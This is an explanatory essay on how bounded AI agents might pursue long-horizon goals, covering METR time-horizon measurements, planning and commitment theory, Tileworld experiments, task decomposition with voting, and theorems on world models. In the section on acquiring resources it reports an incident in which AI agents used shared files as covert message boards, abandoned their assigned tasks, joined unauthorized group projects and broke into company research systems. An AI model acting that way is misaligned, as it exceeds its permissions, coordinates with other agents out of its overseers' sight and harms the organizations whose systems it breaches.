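The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has risen quickly, whereas a fixed error rate per step would have kept them limited to short tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. The last estimate is very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

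According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier plot had shown task length doubling every four months, an eightfold increase per year. METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. These results fit badly with the theory that greater capability brings a general loss of coherence, because an agent has to make many actions serve the same end to finish a task of many hours.

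Agents did less well at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's own researchers.

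Results from real work also suggest that length is only part of the difficulty. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If 3 and 6 hours are typical lengths for the two groups, a constant hazard would make the success rate on the longer tasks the square of the rate on the shorter ones. That would be 5 percent in March and 21 percent in October, and agents did considerably better than that. The kind of work mattered more than the doubling in length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

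In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such data with projections from METR's measurements. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than the projections implied. METR has listed ways its original tasks differ from real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several of them: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake. The last difference is especially relevant to p^n, which assumes that any mistake is fatal. An agent that does well on tasks that allow retries may do much worse on tasks where it has only one attempt.

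Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for an agent that has to work alone for years. If a project consists of ten long tasks in a row and each succeeds half the time, the project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If each task succeeds 95 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

Human task length also differs from a goal's horizon because it counts only working time. If the gardener spends an hour a week on the tree, the first full crop takes eight years but only 416 hours of work, or about ten working weeks. An agent that can do ten weeks' work in one go has shown that it can coordinate many actions, but not that it can wait for a tree to respond or remember in the sixth year why it cut a branch in the second. METR's original tasks also give the agent a fixed goal, and a computer checks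 whether it succeeded. In real workplaces, as Lee notes, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

Success rates also don't distinguish between the kinds of failure that matter for the hot mess theory. An agent that makes a random mistake, one that drifts to another goal, and one that pursues a different goal from the start all fail the task. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine what the agent did in each failed attempt and whether it did the same thing in the next.

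## The view that plans and subgoals make long goals affordable

An agent that has to get 416 weekly decisions right in a row will nearly always fail, and one that compares every possible sequence of them will never finish. Supporters of a more optimistic view reply that a sensible agent instead divides a long goal into problems small enough for a limited agent to solve. A gardener who wants pears in eight years chooses a tree this month, leaves the pruning until winter, and doesn't think about picking until there is fruit. These steps will only lead to a harvest if the gardener sticks to most earlier decisions, so the view begins with a theory of commitment.

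### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the planning theory of intention in the 1980s. On this theory, an intention differs from a strong desire because it settles a question about what to do. A gardener can want both a pear tree and a greenhouse on a plot with room for only one, but can't sensibly intend to have both there. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* summarizes the theory as saying that earlier plans settle questions about the future, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action.

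*Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, lists several requirements that come with adopting a plan. An agent needs a special reason to give the plan up and must fill in the details when the time comes. Its plans must also be possible to carry out together and fit what it believes about the world.

Most plans are partial. Someone may decide to buy a book this afternoon without deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. Leaving these questions open avoids needless conflicts. If they had already decided to pay in cash, they could not also plan to spend all their cash at lunch. If they have only decided to buy the book, they can do both, because they could pay by card.

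Partial plans suit agents that can't foresee much. Suppose a detailed plan has a 1 percent chance each week of becoming obsolete. A plan for the next 10 weeks has a 90 percent chance of lasting, while one that specifies every week for eight years has a 1.5 percent chance. A gardener who commits to the crop and a few stages along the way, and works out the details of each stage only as it approaches, wastes far less thought than one who plans every week at the start.

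### From theory to a design

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses the theory to outline a design for an artificial agent. The agent has beliefs, desires and a set of adopted plans. Its beliefs include a library of recipes, such as how to graft a branch, which it may never use.

Suppose the agent plans to prune the pear tree by the end of February. A component called the means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in the plan, such as pruning on Saturday or hiring someone. It can do this at any time, but must do it before it is too late to prune the tree by the deadline. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. If a neighbour offers the agent a cheap greenhouse that would fit only where the tree stands, the analyser adds the greenhouse to the options.

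A compatibility filter then discards any option that conflicts with the adopted plans. Saturday passes if the agent is free that day, but the greenhouse fails. The agent weighs the remaining options, and its choice becomes a new intention, which limits what it will consider next.

The agent also has a filter override, a list of conditions under which it should consider an option that conflicts with a plan. If the greenhouse is cheap enough to meet one of these conditions, the agent suspends its plan for the tree and compares the two, though it may still keep the tree.

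Filtering saves computation only if it takes much less work than weighing the options. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do in polynomial time for many cases. They also accept imperfect filters, which may be "leaky" and let some incompatible options through, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

Plans can make a search much smaller by ruling out options. If an agent has 10 options each week and its plans rule out seven of them, a full search 10 weeks ahead covers 3^10 = 59,049 sequences instead of 10 billion. But over 60 weeks there are still about 4 × 10^28 sequences, so ruling out options alone doesn't make a long search feasible.

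### When reconsidering pays

Committing to a plan sometimes makes an agent miss a better option. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that repairs computer equipment. The robot takes a new picture tube along to fix a faulty screen, expecting to replace the old one. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to a conflicting option, and bold when it does not.

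| What the robot finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders | Turns it up, which takes far less than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders | Repairs it, but the decision takes more time than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Replaces it as planned, after wasting time |
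| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Carries on | Loses nothing |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | Misses a small gain |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but hard to compare | Carries on | Saves time for more important work |

In the last case, the robot installs the inferior tube but is still right not to have reconsidered. Like any other computation, reconsidering is worthwhile only if the improvement it brings on average exceeds the value of the time it takes.

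The agent rarely knows either amount, and estimating both each time would bring back the regress problem. The override avoids this by applying a fixed rule, such as "reconsider if the new option might save an expensive part". No such rule is always right. If a rule could identify exactly the cases in which deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and switch. Making an agent less likely to waste time reconsidering also makes it more likely to miss a worthwhile change, and vice versa. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent could raise the rule's threshold when it notices a lot of fruitless deliberation and lower it when it notices missed opportunities.

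It is harder to say whether people should judge their own habits of reconsideration purely by results. Bratman defends a more restricted approach for human planners but conjectures that a standard based on consequences may suit the design of artificial planners.

### Commitment in a changing world

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulation for testing such strategies. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how fast this world changes and how the agent reasons.

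Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They scored each agent by the share of the available points it collected by reaching holes. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones.

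A simple calculation shows why the advantage can switch. Suppose a bold agent walks 10 minutes to a hole and finds out only on arrival whether it is still there. A cautious agent stops to check along the way, so the trip takes 12 minutes if its checks are quick or 15 if they are slow, but it heads for a new hole as soon as the old one disappears. If every new hole is equally far away, the agents fill this many holes per 1,000 minutes:

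| Chance per minute that a hole disappears | Bold | Cautious, quick checks | Cautious, slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 78 | 61 |
| 10% | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| 20% | 11 | 15 | 7 |

With quick checks, caution pays once the world changes fast enough. With slow checks, boldness wins at all three speeds.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a version of Tileworld that gave agents more to think about. Besides filling holes, agents had to refuel and could build stockpiles. Tiles that matched the shape of a hole earned more points, and carrying several tiles at once used more fuel. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all.

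More committed agents generally did better. The difference between the most and least committed was modest but statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because agents sometimes completed every task. In the fastest, both kinds of agent failed at almost everything. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world favours commitment because it presents more distractions and leaves less time to consider them, but it also makes each missed opportunity matter more.

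Both experiments therefore show that commitment can help, but their results differ on whether cautious agents do better when the world changes quickly. One possible reason is that deliberation took more effort in the richer Tileworld, as with the slow checks in the table. Pollack had found that agents in the original version had too little to deliberate about for a good test of the trade-off.

Neither experiment tested a goal with a long horizon. An agent in the Tileworld had many separate tasks, and abandoning one hole didn't ruin the next, whereas a gardener who abandons a tree in year five loses five years of work. But the gardener has days or weeks to think about most changes, so occasional reconsideration does little harm. The gardener can also be bold about one part of a plan and cautious about another, for example by rethinking how to treat a disease without reconsidering whether to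 grow pears.

### Splitting a long search

Subgoals save far more computation than filtering does. With 10 actions per step, an undivided search 60 steps ahead covers 10^60 sequences. If the agent knows where it should be after steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, it can run six separate 10-step searches, which cover 6 × 10^10 sequences in total. A computer that checks a billion sequences per second would finish all six searches in a minute. The agent also doesn't have to run them all at the start. It can plan the first 10 steps, carry them out, and use what it has learned to plan the next 10.

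Most of this saving comes from knowing the intermediate points. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a paper on how stored information reduces later computation, gives an example of how much a hint can save. A program that tests every 20-bit string to find the right one may need about a million tests, but each correct bit it receives in advance halves that number, so 10 bits reduce it to 1,024. Similarly, if every 10-step sequence leads to a different place, choosing one good intermediate point from 10^10 takes about 33 bits of information. Choosing all five takes about 166 bits, which the agent must get from experience, instruction or some other calculation.

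If the agent doesn't know which points are good, the amount of search depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose it could be in any of 1,000 states after each 10-step stage, and how it got there doesn't matter. It can search from every state at the start of each later stage, for a total of about 5 × 10^13 sequences. This approach, a form of dynamic programming, is still manageable. If each stage instead multiplies the number of possible states by 10^10, the total returns to about 10^60.

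The stages also mustn't interact too much. Hard pruning in one stage might expose the tree to disease in the next, so a plan that is best for one stage can be bad for the whole. Suppose each stage has one of 10 possible side effects. If a side effect matters only in the following stage, the agent has to consider about 5 × 10^11 sequences to plan for every possibility. If every stage's side effect lasts until the end, the agent has to plan the sixth stage for 10^5 combinations of side effects, and the total rises to about 10^15 sequences. Even this is a tiny fraction of 10^60, so some interaction is tolerable if an agent can summarize its effects briefly. The worst case is a stage in which every small detail might matter later.

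Splitting a problem also limits the quality of the solution. Six excellent short plans don't combine into an excellent long one if the best route doesn't pass through the chosen subgoals. A gardener whose first subgoal is a tall tree may get one quickly and then find that a shorter tree would have borne more fruit. Splitting usually gives a bounded agent a good plan, but it doesn't guarantee the best one.

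### A million steps without an error

An agent with a complete plan can still fail by making mistakes as it carries out the plan. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate collapsed with more disks.

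Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which went into the next request, so its input never included a long record of its earlier work. *LEAD* (2026) calls the same method atomic decomposition and describes it as a way to stop errors from building up through that record. But a model given only the current position also can't trace an earlier error to its source.

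To prevent errors from getting through, the system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 1 in 10^456. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and requiring three raises it to 99.9 percent. A less accurate model needs a larger lead. At p = 0.99, a lead of four gives a 98.9 percent chance, and at p = 0.9, a lead of eight gives 97.6 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.999, each vote added to the required lead makes tasks feasible that are about a thousand times longer.

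Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and their system completed the puzzle without an error. They calculate that voting would be far less efficient if each request covered many moves, because the model would rarely get a whole sequence right. With a 0.99 probability of getting each move right, it would complete 1,000 moves correctly about once in 23,000 attempts.

Voting works only if the mistakes are mostly independent. If the model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23 percent. The researchers found that the model made more mistakes in very long answers, and that badly formatted answers tended to come with confused reasoning. They discarded both kinds, which reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong.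 Some moves were still unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. It has perfect intermediate points. To move 20 disks, a player moves the upper 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the 19 back on top of it. These stages barely interact, because any disk can sit on the largest. The model needs no record of the past beyond the disks' current positions and the last move. Each step has one correct answer, so a program can count identical votes, and the puzzle doesn't change while the votes come in. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models could carry it out.

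Most long projects lack some of these features. Nobody has a complete strategy for growing pears on a particular plot, and two good gardeners may recommend different cuts for good reasons. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, which includes finding a strategy. They report promising early results from a system that also voted on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but leave open whether some important problems have no useful decomposition, or none that can feasibly be found. Their main result is strong evidence that length alone does not prevent an unreliable agent from completing a task, but much weaker evidence that such an agent could work out how to complete an unfamiliar eight-year project.

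### Reusing earlier work

A bounded agent can also make later stages easier by saving what it produces in earlier ones. Sunehag studies work-bounded agents, which have a limited computation budget and can store programs, data and unfinished calculations. Reading observations and choosing what to compute both count toward this budget.

Suppose an agent has to report every week whether the number of rainy weeks so far is odd or even. If it rereads its whole record each time, the report for week n takes n + 1 units of work in Sunehag's model. If it stores the last answer and its place in the record, every report takes 2 units. Over 416 weeks, storing them reduces the total work from 87,152 units to 832. A task that takes more and more work to do from scratch can therefore remain easy for an agent that has kept the right results.

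A stored method can help even with cases the agent has never met. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. Working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But the answer depends only on whether the cell's starting value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. An agent that knows this shortcut can skip every intermediate step, although it still has to find the distant cell. Discovering and proving the shortcut is a separate task, and many processes may not have one.

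Amortised computation of this kind takes effort up front, and a longer horizon gives the agent more time to recover it. Suppose a gardener spends 40 hours writing a guide to the tree's care, which saves half an hour of thought each week but takes six minutes a week to keep up to date. The gardener recovers the 40 hours after 100 weeks and saves a net 126 hours over eight years. If the guide instead saved an hour only in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would save nine hours over the same eight years, and updating it would take almost 42.

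The agent must also protect what it stores. If the guide has a 1 percent chance of being lost each week, and rewriting it would take 20 hours, the expected loss is 12 minutes a week, so making a copy is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. Sunehag also warns that routines that saved work on past tasks may be useless for future ones. The gardener has to guess in year one which notes will matter in year six.

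### Acquiring more resources

An agent can also relax a limit by getting more computing power, money or help, and this extends its horizon much further if it can divide the problem into stages. Ten times as much computation lets an agent plan only one more step if it searches the whole problem at once. If the subgoals are known and the stages don't interact, the same increase lets it plan ten times as many stages, such as 600 steps instead of 60.

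Getting these resources takes time and effort too, so the agent has to decide how much to invest before starting on the goal itself. If it can increase its resources by 1 percent a week by reinvesting all of them, it will have about 63 times as much after 416 weeks. Investing first suits a goal whose work can wait until the end, but a gardener has to plant a pear tree now, because having more resources later won't make it bear fruit sooner.

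Helpers can work on different parts of a problem at the same time. Sunehag cites OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI said the agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. A group can achieve more than any of its members, but Sunehag points out that it may do more total work than a single system with the same combined resources, because its members have to coordinate.

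Coordination can also pull helpers away from the goal. Sunehag describes an incident that OpenAI and investigators at METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026, in which AI agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. Some agents read notes left by earlier ones, abandoned their assigned tasks and joined unauthorized group projects, which led to break-ins at the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The shared files preserved useful findings but also passed on new goals. An agent that divides a long project among many helpers therefore has to use some of the computation it saves to check that they are still working on it.

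## How accurate a world model long-horizon goals require

Splitting a goal into stages saves an agent a great deal of search, but the agent still has to predict what each stage will lead to. This requires a world model, which is information the agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The agent's memory and data limit how good this model can be. Whether those limits rule out long-horizon goals depends on how accurate the model must be and how much of the world it can leave out.

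### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that agents need models comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in a system to keep the outcome steady. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. They concluded that a regulator as successful and simple as possible must be a model of its system, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

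Their proof establishes much less than this. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it might as well use only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though these would be needlessly complex.

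By this definition, a gardener who wraps a tree in fleece every night, whatever the weather, counts as a model of the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original title and summary deeply misleading, and adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copied the state would also count as a model. The measure of success is also odd, because a gardener who killed every tree would achieve the lowest possible entropy.

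Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator. Here, an agent regulates successfully if, from suitable starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within a set of good states forever. An observer can then always describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it senses more. But the observer supplies this description, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't require a good regulator to know much. The gardener with the fleece, for example, needs only the unchanging belief that the weather is of a kind the fleece protects against.

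### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtained a much stronger result by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. If it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s, a). They define a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities. They assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Growing a pear tree meets this assumption only if the gardener can replant after killing the tree.

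A subgoal is to reach any state in a chosen set immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of subgoals in a fixed order, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent.

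Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
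| p = 0.01, δ = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |

At a depth of 10, an agent can be competent with a very rough estimate of a 50 percent probability. At a depth of 1,000, its choices must contain an estimate within 0.024 of the truth. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. At a depth of 100, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be off by 0.015, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

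### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a graft takes with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this offers the agent two alternatives. The agent succeeds if it ties a red ribbon to the tree and then at most k of its next 10 grafts take, or if it ties a blue ribbon and then more than k take. The agent can't improve a graft's chances, so it can only choose which alternative to try, and the ribbon shows the observer its choice.

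If k is 6, the chance that at most k grafts take is 35 percent, so the best agent ties a blue ribbon. If k is 7, the chance is 62 percent, and the agent switches to red. The observer infers a probability of about 0.7 from the switch at 7 out of 10. A less competent agent, with a δ of 0.5, might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which makes the estimate less precise. More grafts make the estimate more precise but the goal deeper. Ten grafts require a depth of 21: one subgoal for the ribbon and two for each graft, because the agent has to return to the right state and then get the right result. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

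This procedure avoids the ambiguity Taylor pointed out, in which two gardeners with different beliefs and values make the same choices. The observer sets the goal, which the agent either achieves or doesn't, so the agent can't offset a false forecast by caring less about wet years.

The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action settles. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal myopic agent can't be used to narrow down the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is best. If watering is more likely than pruning to make a tree look healthy tomorrow, it will water, whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10.

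### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then gave the agents goals of various depths and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. The average errors were:

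| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience improved the estimates much more than deeper goals did, because the procedure cannot extract knowledge that an agent lacks. The procedure also worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The estimates were still good when an agent did well on average, and the error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle.

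Each agent in the experiment had an explicit model and planned with it. The researchers hid this model from their procedure and checked whether they could recover the true probabilities from behaviour alone. The experiment therefore can't show that agents without an explicit model acquire one.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, the extended theorem requires a δ below 0.5, because an agent that chose between two alternatives by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker, at 0.032 instead of 0.024 for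 p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of about 1,000.

The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, which can then achieve a goal without realising it. A gardener might have the goal of healthy roots, for example, and never dig up the tree to check. To choose well between such goals, the gardener needs to know how likely each is to be achieved. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities.

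Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, a bet on 10 grafts covers all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose a graft takes with probability 0.3. The best agent will bet on three failures in a row (34 percent) over one success (30 percent), but on one success over four failures in a row (24 percent), so its choices show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32. For deep goals, the error shrinks roughly like (log n)/n, faster than the original bound of 1/√n. An agent's choices can therefore contain a detailed model even if the agent isn't competent at everything.

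### What the theorem doesn't cover

Both papers still assume an agent competent at a whole family of goals. An agent with one fixed goal may need far less information about the world. Suppose the gardener's tree has 1,000 visible states and there are 10 possible actions. A full table of transition probabilities has 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million entries. A table of the best action for one goal needs only 1,000 entries if the best action depends only on the state, and the pear-growing calendar needs even fewer. Following the calendar may produce pears for years, even though it contains no estimate of what pruning in July would do.

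The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information. An agent that had memorised the right response to every goal would satisfy the theorem without ever predicting anything. Limited memory makes such memorisation unlikely for a very general agent, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Storing a model and working out the answers takes much less space than storing all the answers. This is a reason to expect general bounded agents to plan with their models, but it is separate from the theorem.

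A goal's depth is also different from the time it takes. "Eventually get a full crop" has a depth of 1, whether it takes eight weeks or eight years. In the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, even an agent acting at random would achieve it with probability 1, because it has no deadline and can replant as often as necessary. Cifuentes relies on the same fact in the proof for hidden states, and warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The theorem therefore concerns goals with many ordered parts, and implies little about a simple goal that takes a long time. A gardener with a deadline needs to know which actions lead to pears quickly, but neither paper establishes how accurate that knowledge must be.

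For goals that do require an accurate model, data may limit an agent more than memory does. To estimate a 50 percent chance with a typical error of 0.024, an agent needs about 430 independent trials. A gardener who prunes one tree each winter would need about 430 years, so most of the knowledge must come from other trees and other gardeners. Richens and colleagues conclude that where an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, nothing guarantees that it will succeed at deep goals. It will have to learn while it pursues the goal, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds.

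### Models that keep only what affects the plan

A world model doesn't have to reproduce the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that even models for agents with many tasks can omit aspects of the environment that don't help with prediction or decisions. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offers a precise test of what can go. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, the Bellman update, which values a state by adding the immediate reward r to the average value of the states that may follow, discounted by γ:

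r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and every value function v on a given list. Suppose a gardener wants only pears, and pruning brings no immediate reward. If the gardener ignores discounting, the following two models are equivalent:

| State after pruning | Value for pears | True probability | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
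| Healthy with mossy bark | 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Healthy with clean bark | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Diseased | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Pruning has a value of 8.8 under both models. The simplified model is wrong about moss, but this error never affects a decision about pears. Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for distinctions that matter for planning, and suggests that this principle helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess with a model it built itself. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such models can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity, which may use some of that capacity on irrelevant details.

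The simplified model stops working if the goal changes. Suppose the landowner now wants a picturesque tree and values the three states at 10, 6 and 2. Pruning is then worth 6.4, but the simplified model gives 5.2. Each value function added to the list rules out more models. Suppose the list includes a policy for every action and, for every state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The updates then determine the transition probabilities, so only an accurate model passes.

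A long horizon makes it harder to tell what is irrelevant, even for one goal. In the table, moss has no effect on pears, but if it sheltered pests that damaged the crop three years later, the two healthy states would have different values. The gardener could discover this only with a model that included moss. An agent that simplifies its model too early can lose the evidence that the simplification was a mistake.

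### How many bits a model needs

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed, measures how much memory an agent saves by tolerating errors. It gives the smallest number of bits that can describe something while keeping the average error, or distortion, below a chosen level. For a series of independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, the minimum per fact is

1 + D·log₂ D + (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D),

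where D is the share of facts that the description may get wrong.

Suppose a gardener divides an orchard into 1,000 patches and records whether each one drains well. A perfect record takes 1,000 bits, but one with 10 percent of its entries wrong can take as few as 531, and one with 20 percent wrong as few as 278. These are theoretical minimums, which an agent can approach only by encoding many facts together.

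The agent saves many more bits if it counts only errors that affect its goal. If the pear tree's roots reach just 50 patches, the gardener can ignore the other 950, and a perfect record of the relevant ones takes 50 bits. This is the idea behind value equivalence, except that an agent can also accept a small loss of utility to save many bits. Ortega and Braun's model similarly trades utility against information, but in the agent's choices rather than its description of the world. In both cases the agent has to know which errors matter. If it may have to plant another tree anywhere in the orchard, all 1,000 patches matter again.

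### Simplified maps in human planning

People seem to leave out details in much this way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people plan with a construal, a simplified version of a task that includes only some of its causes and effects. A construal's value is the utility of carrying out its plan in the real task, minus one unit for each cause and effect it includes. For example, if overlooking an obstacle would waste four steps, each worth one unit, including it raises the construal's value by three. Including an obstacle that wouldn't change the route lowers the value by one.

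The researchers tested the theory with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had walls in the shape of a cross and seven other obstacles, and participants moved a dot from the start to a goal. In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their mental model of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The result held when the obstacles disappeared after the first move, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

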